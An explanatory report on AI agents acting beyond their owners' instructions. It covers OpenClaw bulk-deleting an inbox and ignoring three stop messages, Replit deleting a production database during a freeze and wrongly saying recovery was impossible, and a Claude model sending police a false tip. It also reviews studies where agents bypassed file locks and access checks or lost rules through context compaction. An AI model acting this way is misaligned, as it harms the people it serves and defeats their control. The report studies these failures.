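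In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was testing OpenClaw, an open-source agent which she ran on a Mac mini at home and messaged from her phone. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks. Yue then asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to."

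The real inbox was much larger, and the agent began deleting emails in bulk. Yue later wrote that the inbox's size had triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces a long session's text with a summary to fit the context window, and that the agent had lost her instruction in the process.

Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts and described her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue ran to the Mac mini and shut down the processes by hand.

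Accounts differ on the damage and on how many times the agent was told to stop. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) puts the loss at more than 200 emails, while IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the director nearly lost all of her professional correspondence. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* counts two orders to stop, but the screenshot shows three.

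The compaction explanation is also Yue's own. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* notes that nobody has published the session logs or a technical report from the developers. Compaction could explain why the agent started deleting without approval, but not why three new messages failed to stop it.

### A freeze that existed only in words

An earlier case involved Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software for its users. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was using it to build an app. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he had also told the agent not to change any code without permission. On 18 July, Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the entire database during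 the freeze.

Two days later, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post that an agent working in development had deleted data from the live production database. He wrote that this "should never be possible." LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces the post.

Neither statement explains why the agent did it. It might have lost the instruction, assumed the code freeze didn't cover data, or understood the freeze and ignored it. In each case, the freeze was only text in a conversation, and the agent still had access to the live database. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones and adding a planning-only mode. These changes would help in all three cases because they don't depend on what the model reads or how it interprets the text.

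### What an apology can show

Both agents later wrote confessions. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the Replit agent as saying it had "panicked instead of thinking." When Yue asked the OpenClaw agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it."

Yue's question repeated the rule, so the model had it in the context window when it wrote that reply. A model writes an apology from the text it can read at that moment, and an angry message and a record of deleted emails are enough to produce a convincing confession. The model could therefore write that it remembered the rule even if the rule was missing from its context window during the deletions, which is Yue's explanation.

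The Replit agent later told Lemkin that restoring the database to an earlier version was impossible, but he tried and it worked. The agent's explanation of its own motives is no more reliable. If a trading agent apologises for ignoring a limit, its owner still needs the log of what the model could read when it placed the order.

### How compaction deletes a rule

Suppose an owner tells an agent, "Find shares I should sell, but don't sell anything until I say so." The agent reads prices and news until its context window is nearly full. The harness then asks a model, usually the same one, to summarise the work so far. The summary might give the goal (trim the portfolio), the progress (three candidates found) and the next step (start with the chipmaker). The harness replaces the older text with this summary.

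If the summary leaves out the owner's condition, nothing in the new context window shows that the condition existed. When a timer next runs the agent, the model reads that it should start with the chipmaker, and it has a tool for selling shares.

OpenClaw's *Compaction* (2026) explains that its harness summarises the older part of a conversation and keeps recent messages intact. A rule given at the start of a session is therefore more likely to be lost than a remark made five minutes ago. Later summaries build on earlier ones, so a rule left out of one summary stays lost unless someone repeats it.

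A crash could make compaction happen sooner. Suppose each market check adds 2,000 tokens and the harness compacts the session at 180,000 tokens, or after 90 checks. An agent that checks every five minutes reaches that point in seven and a half hours, which is longer than a US trading day. If it checks every minute because prices are falling, it takes an hour and a half. An owner who had tested the agent only in short, calm sessions might never have seen it compact anything, just as Yue saw no sign in her small inbox of the problem she would have with the large one.

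### How many rules survive

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the inbox case in August. They asked an agent running the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to suggest deletions but to wait for approval before acting. After the session passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and a scripted user sent a message such as "continue" that did not authorise any deletions.

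The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The summary left out the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with two of the 25 sessions where the summary included it (8%). This makes Yue's explanation plausible, though it can't show what happened on her computer.

When the simulated user restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. The agent can't have lost the instruction in those 13 sessions, since the rule was in the newest message. Repeating a rule helps but doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it.

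In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models in June on nine rules, including a ban on purchases above $100. Each session began with a rule, continued with a long stretch of ordinary work and ended with a request that would break the rule.

| What the model had to go on | Sessions in which it broke the rule |
|---|---|
| The rule in full | 0% |
| A summary of the session that had contained the rule | 30% |
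| No rule at any point | 47% |

The 47% is the right comparison for the 30%, because models sometimes declined these requests even when no rule forbade them. Compaction therefore undid almost two thirds of the rule's effect.

After compaction, the share of sessions in which models broke the rule ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Much of this variation depended on which model wrote the summary. GLM broke the rule in 7% of sessions when it worked from its own summaries and 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. The acting model mattered too, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the rule in only 33% of sessions with DeepSeek's summaries. These last three figures each come from just 15 runs.

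Compaction raised violations of an organisation's own rules, such as the spending limit, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for norms that models learn in training, such as not disclosing someone's social security number. Nearly all of an owner's trading limits are of the first kind. A model doesn't learn in training that holding 15% of an account in one stock is acceptable but 20% is too much.

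Chen deliberately kept the harness's summaries short, which makes the results worse than they might be in a product. When Chen varied the length, 88% of rules survived in summaries of up to 300 words and 23% in summaries of up to 15 words. Compaction did no damage when the rule was in the system message, a set of standing instructions that the harness passes on unchanged.

### Do the studies disagree?

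*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, October 2026) reports a result that seems more reassuring. The study gave newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, long tasks such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program, and varied how soon the harness compacted the session. Those two models' scores hardly changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, did worse at reproducing papers when compaction came early.

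But the same study found that rules disappeared from the summaries. The program-rebuilding task came with three rules against cheating, which banned copying the original program, using the internet and submitting unoriginal work. On average, 0.92 of the three were missing from the first summary and 1.93 from the tenth, even though the harness had prompted the models to keep constraints. Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. The missing rules can't explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first summary.

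Scores held up because the agents could recover most of what they needed from their files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. Similarly, a trading agent can look up its holdings and past orders at the broker, but the broker has no record that the owner said, "Leave the Ford shares alone." The agent could go on trading competently for weeks without that rule.

The estimates of how many rules survive differ more than the scores do:

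| What the researchers checked | Share still present after compaction |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: rules inserted at the start of long sessions | 17% |
| Wang and colleagues: rules already present in coding tasks | 28.6% at most |
| Salle and colleagues: three rules against cheating, first summary | About 69% |
| Salle and colleagues: all constraints in real coding sessions | 81% |
| Salle and colleagues: things not to do or touch, same sessions | About 63% |

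The 81% includes descriptions of what the user wanted built, which the summaries almost always kept. The figure for rules about what not to do, which are closer to what Wang and colleagues tested, is 63%, still far above 17%. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the models and the material. Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller models, and some of their long sessions were unrelated conversations joined together, in which a single rule from the beginning would look unimportant. GPT-5.4-mini's result ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the material.

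The two studies are therefore compatible. Compaction can leave an agent's ability to finish a task almost intact while removing limits on how it does so, and better models lose fewer of those limits. No one has measured how often compaction removes limits from trading instructions.

A separate program can extract the user's rules and attach them to every summary. Wang and colleagues preserved over 90% of the rules this way. The OpenClaw agent told Yue that it had saved her rule to its memory, but that would help only if the harness gave the saved rule back to the model after each compaction.

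### How a stop message gets stuck

Compaction removes old messages, and a new message can also fail to reach the model in time. A model can't read anything while the harness is running the model's tool calls. If the owner types "stop" during a call, the harness has to hold the message, and its settings determine for how long.

Suppose an agent has just written three sell orders, and the owner types "stop" as the first one starts. The current version of OpenClaw's *Steering queue* describes several possible outcomes. If the orders run one at a time, the harness lets the first finish, skips the other two and shows the model the message. If they run together, all three go out before the model reads the message. In another mode, the message waits until the agent's whole run ends, which may include further orders the agent hasn't written yet.

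That last mode was probably the default when Yue's agent was deleting her emails. In a copy of OpenClaw's documentation stored in the openskynet project in April 2026, the default setting collects incoming messages and delivers them after the current run. If Yue hadn't changed it, the model may not have seen any of her messages until it was too late.

OpenClaw also recognised certain exact phrases as commands that stopped the agent without waiting for the model to read them. Right after the incident, OpenClaw (2026) released a test version that added two phrases Yue had typed, "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", to the list. According to the note on the code change, OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the purpose was to catch emergency stop messages "more reliably." This suggests that her phrases had not counted as commands and had gone into the queue as ordinary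 text, although the developers haven't said so.

If so, Yue's instructions arrived late, and a more obedient model would have done no better. Stronger wording wouldn't have helped either, unless it happened to match a phrase on the list.

Replit now makes the same distinction. According to Replit's *Message Queue*, a queued message waits until the agent finishes its current turn, while a separate Stop control interrupts the work. An owner should find out which of these a product offers before needing to stop the agent, and should test it while the agent is busy, because a message sent to an idle agent has nothing to wait behind.

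### When the message arrives in time

A model that reads a new instruction mid-task also has to change what it is doing. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this in April with 165 tasks on simulated websites. Six models started from an incomplete or incorrect request. About 60% of the way through, they received a message that added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail.

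When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about half the tasks within ten further actions and 55% within 30. The weakest model, Mistral Large 3, completed about 23%. Most successful runs adapted quickly, and allowing more than about ten actions made little difference.

These figures don't show how much harm the interruption did, because the comparison runs never received the missing information. The models might have failed some of the tasks even with a complete request from the start. None of the runs included a plain "stop," which should be easier to follow than a new requirement.

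In one failed run, an agent was comparing walking and driving times on a map when the user changed the starting point. The agent read the message but left the old starting point in the form, so it reported times for the wrong route. A trading agent could easily make the same mistake by acknowledging that the owner wants to sell 50 shares instead of 500, then submitting the order with 500 still in the form.

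*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) tested how models respond to interruptions while reasoning about maths and coding problems. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and demanded an answer, some models kept reasoning inside the answer, which could make the answer up to ten times longer. When the researchers sent a correction, models sometimes doubted it and continued with the original problem. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late.

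A request to hurry caused a third problem, which Wu and colleagues call "panic." The model almost immediately stops reasoning and gives a wrong answer. The term doesn't imply that the model feels anything. The request did little harm on easy problems, but on hard ones accuracy dropped by up to 30%. In one place the paper attributes over 90% of the new errors to panic, and in another it attributes up to 80% of the lost performance to it, so panic's exact share is uncertain.

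An owner watching prices fall might well type "hurry up and get me out." Selling one holding is easy, so the request might do no harm. But choosing which of ten holdings to sell, while keeping each remaining one below 15% of the account, takes several steps of arithmetic that a model told to hurry could skip. This is only an analogy, because the experiments used mostly open-weight models and no trading tools.

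### Four things "stop" can mean to a trader

An agent can misread even a message that arrives at once, because "stop" has several meanings in trading. It may mean to place no new orders, to cancel open orders, or to close all positions, which for an owner of shares means selling them. It may also mean to set a stop order.

Suppose an account holds $10,000 in cash and 200 shares priced at $50. It has an open limit order to buy 100 more at $46, and the agent plans to buy another 50 at eleven o'clock. The price is falling, and the owner types "stop." By eleven the price is $45, and by the close it is $40. If every order fills at its stated price, and the agent does only what one meaning requires, these are the results:

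| Meaning of "stop" | What the agent does | What still happens | Loss by the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place no new orders | Skips the eleven o'clock purchase | The open order buys 100 shares at $46 | $2,600 |
| Cancel open orders | Cancels the order at $46 | The agent buys 50 shares at $45 | $2,250 |
| Close all positions | Sells 200 shares at $50 | Both purchases go through, leaving 150 shares | $850 |
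| Set a stop order | Places an order to sell 200 shares if the price falls to $45 | Both purchases go through and the stop order fills, leaving 150 shares | $1,850 |

Ignoring the message would have cost $2,850. The third row may be the most surprising, because the agent sells everything and the owner still ends the day with shares. To exit the position and stay out of it, the agent has to do the first three things together. In a real crash, the sale would probably fill below $50, and the stop order might fill below $45.

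Selling isn't always the safer choice. If the price had touched $45 and then closed at $55, an owner who wanted only to halt the purchases would have gained $1,000 on the original 200 shares. An agent that sold them at $50 would have given up that gain, and one that set the stop order would have lost $1,000.

If the owner says only "stop", without any context, the agent should place no new orders, cancel any open order that would add to the holdings, and ask whether the owner also wants to sell. It shouldn't cancel every open order automatically, because one of them may be a stop order that protects the owner from a larger loss. Waiting for the answer may cost money, but it lets the owner decide whether to sell.

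Shutting down the agent, as Yue did, stops it only in the first sense. An order that has reached the broker no longer depends on the agent, so the purchase at $46 would still go through with the computer switched off. OpenClaw describes a similar limit in its own system, where interrupting the agent's wait for a background command leaves the command running. To stop the purchase, the owner has to cancel the order at the broker, and in a fast market it may fill before the cancellation arrives. An exchange can halt trading for everyone, but the owner can't control that.

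"Stop" can also mean a stop-loss order, so if a harness treated every message containing the word as an emergency, "Set a stop at $45" would shut down the agent and leave the shares unprotected. OpenClaw avoids this by requiring the whole message to match a listed phrase, but it then treats "Stop buying, it's crashing" as ordinary text, which may wait in the queue. Separate buttons for pausing the agent, cancelling orders and selling everything would avoid both problems if they worked without the model.

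## How often do agents do more than they were asked?

Summer Yue asked her agent only to suggest emails to delete, and it deleted them, probably after compaction had removed her instruction. Agents also overstep when they still have the full request. If a customer asks which holdings look weak, for example, the agent may sell one.

Three studies from 2026 measured how often agents do more than they were asked, mostly on software and office tasks. The rates ranged from under 1% to 94% of runs, depending on the situation, so no single figure applies to agents in general.

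### What counts as overstepping

An action is beyond scope if the user hasn't authorised it. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also require that the action changed something or read something sensitive, which a program can check. A plan the agent never carried out doesn't count. They apply the term only to harmless requests, where nobody is trying to trick the agent and it could finish the job without overstepping.

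An agent can exceed its authority without causing any damage. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, borrow this idea from agency law, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf and under their control. In their example, an agent asked to suggest emails for deletion deletes a few itself. The emails are promotions, so the owner loses nothing of value, but the agent has made a decision the owner had kept for themselves.

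Overstepping can be either a misreading or an overridden instruction.

### Where an agent finds permission

A request implies permission for some steps it doesn't mention. A customer who asks for $200 of Ford stock has agreed to let the agent look up the price. But an agent can infer too much permission this way. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to make a failing software test pass and did so by disabling the access check that was blocking the test.

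An agent may also treat access as permission. If it has a tool for selling shares, or finds a password that works, nothing technical stops it from using either. Zhang and colleagues point out that being able to delete files doesn't make it acceptable to delete them. The same applies to selling shares through a brokerage's tool.

Finally, an agent may assume an action is allowed because its instructions don't forbid it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes a case in which a Claude model submitted a sensitive form on a real website. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model was Claude Haiku 4.5, and its task on 18 July was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model sent a police department an invented tip about an unsolved homicide.

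Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation. The instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions." Most people would have understood, without a separate rule, that they shouldn't send the police a false tip.

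Anthropic's report also covers cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its own web tool. The company says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the security incidents it had disclosed earlier in the year. It still turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. A developer can see far more of its models' activity than outsiders can, but it also chooses what to publish. Examples like these show that overstepping happens outside benchmarks, but not how often.

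### Five hundred harmless requests

Qu and colleagues published the first of the three studies in May. They wrote 500 scenarios for coding agents, each with a harmless request and at least one trap. A trap is an action that would complete or extend the work but that the user hadn't authorised. In one scenario, the user casually asks the agent to clean up a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and the last is the only copy of some passwords. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

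The researchers ran about 7,500 trials on four products and six models, with approval prompts switched off. A program checked the files and the record of the agent's actions afterwards. These are the shares of runs in which the agent overstepped, for the three models tested in every product:

| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
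| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The same model overstepped far more often in some products than in others. With MiniMax, Claude Code overstepped in 59 of 500 runs and OpenHands in one of 485. OpenHands completed 74.8% of its tasks, slightly more than the other three products, so doing less doesn't by itself explain its lower rate. Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenHands asking before it continues. But they had switched off its approval prompts too, so it isn't clear which part of the harness made the difference.

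The Sonnet column is less reliable than the other two. In Claude Code, 8.8% of Sonnet's runs reportedly included a critical violation. That would be 44 runs out of 500, but the study's total is only 14 critical violations, so the 27.7% probably comes from far fewer than 500 runs.

The checking program was also somewhat strict. In a sample of 50 runs, it flagged 25 as overstepping, and human reviewers agreed with 19 of those. It flagged every run that the reviewers did.

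### Reading a boundary and inferring one

The study's best-known result comes from a smaller set of 76 scenarios, which the researchers ran twice in Claude Code. The two versions of the prompt were identical except that one included a block of text stating what the user had agreed to.

| Model in Claude Code | Overstepped with the scope stated | Overstepped without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
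| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

GLM's rise from 0.0% to 17.1% represents 13 of 76 scenarios. The effect was much smaller in the full set of 500, where GLM overstepped in 14.4% of the scenarios that said nothing about scope and 11.8% of those that stated it explicitly. That 2.6-point gap could easily be due to chance. The full set also varied four other features of each scenario, which may have hidden part of the effect. The researchers picked the 76 scenarios by hand, and they treat the larger figure as an upper bound for situations that are especially sensitive to wording. Results on the small set were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the test with a different random seed, MiniMax's rate without the scope statement was 6.6% instead of 21.1%.

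Qu and colleagues conclude that an agent given a written boundary stops working out where the limits are and just checks its actions against the text. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, interprets the result the same way. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't show it, because a careful human assistant would also make fewer mistakes after being told what was off limits. The written boundary contains information that the request lacks.

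An instruction that leaves out some of what the owner wants protected would better test whether an agent understands the reason behind it. Suppose an owner writes, "Don't sell the Ford shares, my father left them to me," and the account also holds General Motors shares that arrived in the same transfer. An agent that only matches text might sell the General Motors shares, while one that understood the reason would leave them alone or ask. The false police tip resembles text matching, since the model avoided the listed actions but took one that wasn't listed, though this is a single case involving a small model.

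The result implies that when a developer tests a trading agent with prompts that spell out which holdings it may touch, the test measures whether the agent obeys a written limit. The test provides little evidence of what the agent will do when a customer types "tidy up my account" and assumes the agent will know what to leave alone.

### Forty-four real cases

Zhang and colleagues published a broader benchmark in October. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions, and developed them into 286 tasks in ten areas, including office work, travel and finance. For each task they recorded the user's instruction, what counts as finishing the job, and which actions are unauthorised. The agent could complete every task without taking an unauthorised action, but nothing blocked it from taking one. A simulated user answered the agent's questions but never gave a warning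 unprompted.

Each task also put some pressure on the agent. The researchers identified 14 sources of pressure, which they call triggers. Five are instruction-level, meaning that they come from the user's own words or settings. The other nine are environment-level and come from whatever else the agent encounters, and two of those are deliberate attacks. The trading examples in this table are illustrations and weren't part of the benchmark:

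| Level | Trigger | What it might look like in a brokerage account |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The request doesn't say how far to go | "Clean up my losers" |
| Instruction | An expired instruction still seems to apply | Last month's "sell Ford if it bounces", written before the owner changed plans |
| Instruction | A setting conflicts with a new request | A 10% cash minimum, then "put everything in the fund" |
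| Environment | Something tempting sits next to the task | While selling one stock, the agent sees another falling faster |
| Environment | The permitted route is slower than a shortcut | Cash arrives tomorrow, but selling something else would raise it today |
| Environment | Someone without authority makes a case for it | The owner's brother messages that the owner would want to sell |
| Environment, malicious | A forged document changes the apparent limits | A fake notice says the owner has approved the sale |

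Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The runs covered four recent models in three harnesses, each at low and high reasoning effort. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort in OpenAI's harness to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in the same harness.

This time the harness made little difference. OpenHands, which had looked cautious in May, averaged 18.1%, compared with 19.7% for OpenAI's harness and 19.6% for Anthropic's. The two studies don't contradict each other, because the versions, models and tasks had all changed, but a harness that was restrained on one set of tasks may not be as restrained on another.

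Agents also took an unauthorised action in 19.1% of completed runs, so finishing the task didn't mean they had stayed within scope. More reasoning didn't help overall, with a rate of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort, though the rate fell for GPT-5.6 Sol and rose for Claude Sonnet 5. As in UnderSpecBench, the possible damage had little effect on how often agents overstepped. In matched tasks, they did so in 17.9% of runs when the action would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be chance.

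In Zhang and colleagues' 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents did more than they were asked 23.5% of the time under ordinary pressure and 17.6% of the time when someone had planted malicious text. One possible reason is that developers train models to resist planted commands but have paid less attention to tempting shortcuts. The study doesn't give separate rates for instruction-level and environment-level triggers, so we can't tell from it whether clearer instructions or a less distracting environment would help more.

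Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked the user a question before finishing, and in 21.6% of the other runs. The questions may not have caused the difference, because a model that is careful enough to ask may be careful in other ways. In 214 of the 313 runs that included both a question and an unauthorised action, the agent asked its first question only after it had overstepped.

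A smaller experiment repeated 30 tasks three times with every combination of model and harness. In 24.3% of these sets of three, the agent overstepped at least once. If every run had an independent 19% chance of overstepping, the figure would be about 47% (1 − 0.81³). The lower figure suggests an agent tends to overstep on the same tasks each time, so trying an instruction a few times with simulated money could give an owner some idea of whether the agent will overstep on it.

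The 19.2% is probably higher than the rate in everyday use, because every task came from a known failure and included some pressure to overstep. But the scoring counted only the unauthorised actions listed for each task, so it would have missed any others.

### Does a realistic setting change the rate?

Models sometimes notice that they are being tested and behave differently, which could make any of these rates misleading. In November, Lim and Neo (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* by using 100 recorded sessions between real programmers and a coding agent. They cut each session partway through and had the tested model continue it, while a second model played the user and supplied the results of tool calls. They judged only what the tested model did after the cut.

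The second model steered each session into one of three situations, and the researchers counted how often the tested model did what the situation tempted it to do:

| Situation | Unauthorised action | Rate across three models |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own login fails, and a colleague's is in a nearby file | Using the colleague's login | 1% to 6% |
| The user only asks questions | Changing files | 6% to 31% |
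| A file the agent needs to edit is locked | Getting around the lock | 87% to 94% |

The figures for the colleague's login are low partly because the agent never came across it in some sessions. Some of the file changes were also trivial, such as edits to comments. On a broader scale of overeagerness from 1 to 10, about seven in ten sessions scored 1, the lowest score.

The method made the sessions more convincing. When a judging model compared transcripts with real ones, it picked the continued sessions as real 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the genuine sessions they came from and 29% for sessions invented from scratch. Five of the 900 continued sessions contained a remark from the tested model that something might be artificial, and none contained an explicit statement that it was being tested.

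Lim and Neo used the invented sessions to compare realism, not overeagerness, so their study can't show whether realism raises or lowers the rate of overeagerness. The rates ran from 1% to 94% across three situations that looked about equally real, so the situation clearly matters much more than small differences in realism.

The locked file also tests whether models follow a written boundary. With no rule, a model could reasonably take the lock for a fault and fix it. When the sessions were repeated with a project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer got around the lock in any session, so the missing rule probably explains most of their original behaviour. Kimi K3 still got around it in 13 of 100 sessions. At least one of these was a clear case of overriding an instruction, since Kimi described the rule as "a hard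 constraint" and then wrote that it needed to work around it.

### Selling Ford to buy bonds

Suppose an owner has $14,000 in a stock fund, $6,000 in a bond fund and $2,000 in Ford shares, and types, "Rebalance my two funds to 60/40." The agent needs to move $2,000 from the stock fund to the bond fund. The cash from the stock fund won't arrive until tomorrow, so the agent also sells the Ford shares and uses that money to buy the bonds today. If prices don't change, this is the account a day later:

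| Holding | Before | If the agent waits for the cash | If it also sells Ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock fund | $14,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Bond fund | $6,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Ford shares | $2,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| Cash | $0 | $0 | $2,000 |

Both versions reach 60/40, so a test that checked only the target would pass them both.

This could be called helpful because the owner asked for a result and left the method to the agent. People delegate work to avoid approving every step. The agent also got the owner into bonds a day sooner, and the owner can buy back the Ford shares with the $2,000.

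The argument against selling the Ford shares is that the owner asked the agent to rebalance two funds, which doesn't obviously give it authority to choose another holding to sell. The sale may also create a tax bill, and the shares may cost more to buy back.

The wording matters most. If the owner had written "rebalance my account to 60/40", the Ford shares would count as part of the stocks, and selling some would be an ordinary way to reach the target. It also matters whether the sale was necessary. A request can imply permission for a step the job requires, but this agent could have avoided the sale by waiting a day. Past dealings could change the answer too, for example if the owner had told the agent to use the Ford shares whenever it was short of cash.

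On the facts given, the Ford sale was unauthorised, whether or not it made money. The agent should have sold $2,000 of the stock fund, told the owner that the bond purchase would follow the next day, and offered the Ford sale as an option.

In a falling market, waiting a day would look more expensive and the shortcut more attractive. None of these studies varied market conditions, so they can't show whether agents would then take the shortcut more often. The owner could restrict the agent to the two funds in code, which would block the Ford sale however the model interpreted "rebalance".

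## What has gone wrong with real money, and who bears the loss?

In February 2026, a cryptocurrency agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to give a stranger about $320 and instead sent tokens with a market value of roughly $440,000. Nik Pash, the OpenAI employee who built the agent, had given it a wallet holding $50,000 and an X account a few days earlier. Pash's explanation points to a different failure from the misread instruction that press accounts describe.

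### A tip of 52 million tokens

Strangers had created a cryptocurrency named after the agent and given its wallet about 5% of all the tokens. The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the tokens and sent them, with a mocking remark, to people who begged it for money. On 22 February, according to HodlFM, an X user wrote that an uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL (about $320 in the Solana blockchain's currency) for treatment.

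Pash explained what happened next under the name pashpashpash, in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the same harness as Summer Yue's. An overlong tool name had crashed its session, so Pash started a new one, which reloaded the agent's saved files but not the old conversation. The agent read its past messages and resumed tipping, but it didn't learn that it already held 52 million tokens. It bought 4 SOL's worth, checked its balance, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent all of it.

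At the market price of about 0.84 cents a token, $320 would have bought about 38,000 tokens, so the agent sent nearly 1,400 times what it intended. It could have found the right number by subtracting the balance before the purchase from the balance afterwards.

If Pash is right, the agent understood the request and bought the right amount, but then made an execution error by using the wrong balance. The crash had removed a fact about the wallet from the agent's context window, not an instruction. Pash had already told the agent to "make no mistakes," and clearer wording wouldn't have helped.

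An X user called Branch suggested instead that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and misplaced the decimal point by three places. That would also be an execution slip. But a thousandfold error would have matched the wallet's entire balance only by coincidence, whereas Pash's account explains why the agent sent everything. The agent said in its own post that it had tried to send "four dollars," which doesn't help decide between the two explanations.

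Even so, some accounts still call the case a misreading. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an AI-incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes the transfer to a misinterpreted request. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) uses the case to introduce the danger of an agent misreading a plain-language instruction.

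The size of the loss is also uncertain. The agent put it at $250,000 and Pash at $450,000. But SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that the recipient sold all the tokens within about 15 minutes for only around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers. Pash couldn't have sold them quickly at the market price either, so $40,000 is a better guide to what the wallet lost in cash. A patient seller might have got much more.

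The tokens had cost Pash nothing, and the publicity brought in trading fees. By the end of the day, the wallet held over $300,000. Brokerage customers can't expect to recover losses from their agents' mistakes this way.

### Few known cases at the brokerages

It is much harder to find documented cases of customers losing money at Robinhood, Public, SoFi or Coinbase because an agent misunderstood them. Some could have arisen in November 2026, when the S&P 500 dropped well over 5% in five trading days and entered a correction, usually defined as a fall of at least 10% from a recent high.

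Kawa (2026) reported in *Retail capitulates with biggest day of selling in 2026* that Robinhood's retail traders did their heaviest net selling of the year on Friday 20 November, a day after one of their largest days of net buying. Kawa writes for Sherwood News, which Robinhood owns. The figures are for retail traders as a whole, so we can't tell from them whether any agent sold against its owner's wishes. Kawa also saw no outright panic, so that week was a milder test than the flash crash of 2010.

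The small number of known cases is only weak evidence that the mistakes are rare, partly because the accounts are so small. Suppose one in a thousand agent accounts at Robinhood lost 10% of its balance to an unwanted trade. With about 200,000 accounts averaging $1,250, 200 customers would lose an average of $125 each, or $25,000 in total. Few would hire a lawyer or call a journalist. The Information reported in July that customers were mostly experimenting with these accounts and that some used them mainly for research, which gave many agents little opportunity to make an expensive mistake.

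Some customers won't realise that an agent misread their instructions. They may see an unwanted purchase as good judgement if it rises in value, or blame a loss on the market if prices are falling generally.

Complaints can also get lost. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, for employees who tested its in-app agent before release, warns that the agent doesn't log or pass on complaints. If a tester had typed "you sold the wrong shares" into the chat, the complaint wouldn't have reached the company. Robinhood's customer agreement sends disputes to arbitration, and those settled privately seldom become public.

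### What the customer agrees to

Finder reviewed the disclosures of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull in August and concluded that all five leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer. The details differ:

| Product | What the customer is responsible for | What the company says about checks |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood's agent accounts | All risk for orders the agent places | It doesn't control, supervise, monitor or audit the agents, but support staff can review a disputed trade |
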